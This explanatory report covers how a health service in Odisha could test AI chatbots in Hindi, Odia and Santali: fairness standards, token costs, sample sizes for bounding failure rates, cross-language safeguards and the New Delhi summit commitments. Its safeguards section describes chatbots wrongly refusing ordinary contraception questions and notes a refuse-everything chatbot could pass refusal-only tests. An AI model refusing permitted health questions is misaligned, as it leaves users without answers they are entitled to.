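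The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports a larger round after the pilot, with more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas, and over 100,000 ratings by people. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, presents the results. The round covers at most half of India's 22 scheduled languages, so many services would still have to run their own version. The pilot shows that this is affordable. Karya paid 10 rupees per question written and 20 rupees per rating task, so writing 270 questions and rating one model's answer to each once would cost about 8,100 rupees, or roughly $90, in fees. Training, coordination and expert review would cost much more.

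### Three standards of fairness

The service could mean at least three things by treating speakers of the three languages fairly:

- **Equal performance:** the chatbot works equally well in every language.
- **A minimum standard:** the chatbot is good enough in every language, even if it is better in some.
- **Equal cost:** a conversation costs the same in every language, whether the service or the user pays.

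These standards can lead to different choices. Sarvam Audio's error rate is 9.0 points higher in Odia than in Hindi, while IndicConformer's is only 6.2 points higher. IndicConformer is therefore the fairer system if equal performance is the only standard. But it makes more errors than Sarvam Audio in both languages, so choosing it would not help speakers of either language. If the minimum standard is an error rate of at most 20%, both systems meet it in Hindi and Odia, while Gemini 3 Pro meets it in Hindi and narrowly misses it in Odia.

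Equal cost is hard to achieve because developers usually charge by the token, and Odia text takes more tokens than Hindi. By Shravan's counts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS tokenizer uses 1.64 tokens per word in Hindi and 6.79 in Odia. A 300-word conversation therefore takes about 490 tokens in Hindi and 2,040 in Odia. At one dollar per million tokens, 10,000 such conversations would cost $4.92 in Hindi and $20.37 in Odia.

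If the service instead gives every user the same 500 tokens, Hindi speakers get about 305 words and Odia speakers 74. Costs are then equal, but an Odia speaker's answer may stop before the part about when to see a doctor. Counting tokens per word exaggerates the difference somewhat, and a different model can shrink it a great deal. With Sarvam-30B's tokenizer, Odia takes only about 1.4 times as many tokens per word as Hindi.

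Token prices are often a small part of the bill, and human help can cost far more. In a hypothetical service that requires acceptable answers to 85% of questions, the chatbot reaches 95% in Hindi, 88% in Odia and 70% in Santali. Having a Santali-speaking health worker check every answer raises the Santali figure to 90%, but increases the cost of a conversation from one rupee to 20. The service now meets its standard in all three languages, but the scores are still unequal and the costs are further apart than before. Checking 5,000 Santali conversations a month adds 95,000 rupees, which could pay for 95,000 more conversations in Hindi.

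For health advice, the first priority should be meeting a minimum standard in every language, because dangerous advice in Santali is no more acceptable if the Hindi advice is equally dangerous. But a minimum gives a developer no reason to improve Odia once it passes, so the service should also publish the gap between languages. A public service can cover the extra cost of Odia and Santali, as it does when it runs a clinic in a remote village, while a company that charges by the token passes that cost on to users.

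### Withhold the service or offer it with a warning

If the Santali chatbot falls below the minimum and the service can't afford a health worker to check it, the service has to decide whether to launch it anyway with a warning.

One argument for launching is that some Santali speakers would otherwise use the Hindi chatbot and half understand it, ask a relative, or ask nobody. An organization in the Samiksha pilot said chatbots can help people who are ashamed to ask certain questions or who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. Withholding the service also means nobody collects the questions needed to improve it. And many adults would rather judge a flawed tool themselves than have an official decide for them.

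A warning that a chatbot may make mistakes helps only if users can act on it. Someone who asks whether a fever is dangerous usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and a general warning doesn't help them do so. People also soon stop noticing a message that appears every time. Once a Santali chatbot exists, a government may also feel less pressure to hire nurses who speak Santali.

Some of this disagreement is about facts that the service can measure. Suppose 1,000 Santali speakers each ask a question. With the chatbot, 700 get a correct answer and 30 get dangerous advice. Without it, 300 find a correct answer elsewhere and 20 get dangerous advice. The chatbot adds 400 correct answers and ten pieces of dangerous advice. That may be worth it for questions about clinic opening hours, where a wrong answer is rarely dangerous, but not for questions about medicine doses in pregnancy.

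The service can therefore make separate decisions about different parts of the chatbot. It could offer Santali speakers answers to common questions, written and checked by a health worker, with recordings for people who don't read. The software would only have to match a question to the right answer, and could pass everything else to a person. The matching would still need testing, because responding to a question about bleeding in pregnancy with the answer about periods could do serious harm. If nobody is available to take the difficult questions, the case for withholding open-ended medical advice is much stronger.

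### How much a small test can rule out

Before launch, the service might have nurses read the chatbot's answers to 50 Santali questions. Even if they find no dangerous answers, the failure rate could be high.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

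If a model gives n answers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 approximates −ln(0.05). Fifty clean answers leave an upper bound of about 6%. To rule out a failure rate of 2%, a service in Hindi, Odia and Santali needs about 150 clean trials in each language, or 450 in total. Clean trials in Hindi can't replace trials in Santali, because the model may behave differently in Santali.

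Samiksha has 270 questions per language. If a model answered all of them safely, that would rule out an overall failure rate above about 1.1% in that language. But the questions are split evenly among eight topics and a ninth group for everything else, so only 30 are about maternal health. Safe answers to all 30 would only rule out a failure rate above about 10% for that topic.

The rule also holds only if the questions are independent and typical of real use. A service learns little about how it handles diabetes by asking about the same fever in 150 slightly different ways. Hamna and colleagues note that questions people make up tend to be less urgent than those they ask in practice, so the service should add questions from real chatbot logs. Reviewers can also miss failures. If they catch only half of the dangerous answers, 150 trials with no detected failures rule out only failure rates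 above about 4%, rather than 2%.

If the service demands a perfect result, it can reject a fairly safe chatbot more often than not. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 150 trials without a failure only 47% of the time. A larger test can allow for some failures. To allow one failure and still rule out a rate of 2%, the service needs about 240 trials.

Even a failure rate well below 2% may be too high for the worst errors. At 100,000 conversations a month, a 2% rate produces 2,000 failures. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and few services could run that many in Santali. For rare and serious errors, it makes more sense to restrict what the chatbot may answer and keep checking its conversations after launch.

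### Safeguards outside English

A health chatbot should refuse some requests and refer some users to a doctor or an emergency number. Developers teach models to do this partly with examples of requests and good replies. If most of these examples are in English, the behaviour may not carry over fully to Odia or Santali. The model may fail to recognize a dangerous request, or it may misread an ordinary question about contraception and refuse to answer.

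Government bodies have begun to test whether safeguards work equally well across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with partners from several other countries. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, and found that the safeguards' effectiveness varied with both the language and the type of harm. The exercise is good evidence that English results aren't enough. It doesn't show how large the problem is in current commercial models, or in Santali, which it didn't include.

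Uppadhyay and colleagues call safety testing for low-resource languages "effectively nonexistent". The Odisha service would therefore need to write its own tests with Santali-speaking health workers. These would need to cover both requests the chatbot should refuse and sensitive questions it should answer, because a chatbot that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test that counts only failures to refuse.

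### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, leading AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. One is to publish anonymized data on how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", calls for checking that AI systems work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", in the official wording quoted by Uppadhyay and colleagues.

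Lists of the signatories differ. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consulting firm The Asia Group, adds Amazon and Cohere.

Both commitments are voluntary. According to The Asia Group, the usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. The Asia Group's summary of the language commitment mentions no list of languages, number of test items or pass mark, and a company could keep a promise without these by adding one Hindi test.

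Some signatories have published relevant work since February. Microsoft researchers produced the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, which cites the commitment as a reason for better testing. Anthropic has published new Hindi and Bengali scores for its models. OpenAI released IndQA in 2025, before the summit, so it wasn't a response to the commitment. The Odisha service could not learn from any of this work whether a model gives safe health advice in Santali.

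Three days before the commitments, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of local tasks in areas such as farming and law, and that it planned to make the tests public. It also described an effort to improve its models' training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Urdu but not Odia or Santali. Starting with the most widely spoken languages reaches the most people for the money, but it can widen the gap between those languages and the rest.

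Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments but want independent groups to run evaluations and companies to publish detailed results regularly. They point out that companies can choose their own evaluators by controlling who may examine their models. As an example of what translation can miss, they cite tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in the West, so a translated health test may barely mention it. The Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises to track whether companies keep their summit commitments. That will be difficult unless someone first defines what keeping this commitment would involve.

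### Voice of India and claims to cover 22 languages

In August 2026, AI4Bharat and the media company Josh Talks turned Voice of India into a broader testing platform. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), it will test language models as well as speech software, on subjects including safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian law. It is meant to help governments and companies decide what to deploy, which is the help the Odisha service needs.

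So far, the detailed results are about speech. Besides the April benchmark, they include Josh Talks' draft report on a single product, *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026). Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) shows the value of realistic recordings by comparing Tamil results on Voice of India with those on FLEURS, a public speech test in which people read prepared sentences aloud. GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate rises from 18.6% on FLEURS to 64.2% on Voice of India, while Sarvam Audio's is 14.2% on both.

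The platform describes itself as independent, but AI4Bharat also builds IndicConformer, one of the systems in the speech ranking. Most of the test recordings are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also keeps outsiders from checking the transcripts. Josh Talks says native-speaking linguists compiled the accepted spellings, but Bhogale and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash listed and pruned them, with people reviewing some disputed cases. An outside check of a few hundred recordings per language would make the rankings easier to trust.

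Indian developers already advertise broad coverage. *IndicVoices* (2024) introduced IndicASR as the first speech recognition model to support all 22 scheduled languages. At the 2026 summit, Sarvam launched the language models Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, which The Asia Group describes as covering 22 Indian languages.

"Support" can mean that a model accepts text in a language, that its training data included the language, or that someone has tested the model in that language and found it good enough. The public evidence for Sarvam's models covers far fewer than 22 languages. Their MILU scores cover ten Indian languages, and *IndicDBBench* tested Sarvam-105B in five. Sarvam-30B's low scores on *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* show that a model may be unreliable even in a language in which it has been tested.

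These models may still be the best available for Santali, since a developer that deliberately collected Santali text has an advantage over one that didn't. The Odisha service could ask Sarvam and its competitors for the same evidence: the number of Santali test items, the script they used, who wrote and graded them, and the number of dangerous answers. A developer that can't provide this may still have a good Santali model, but the service would have to pay for the 150 trials itself.
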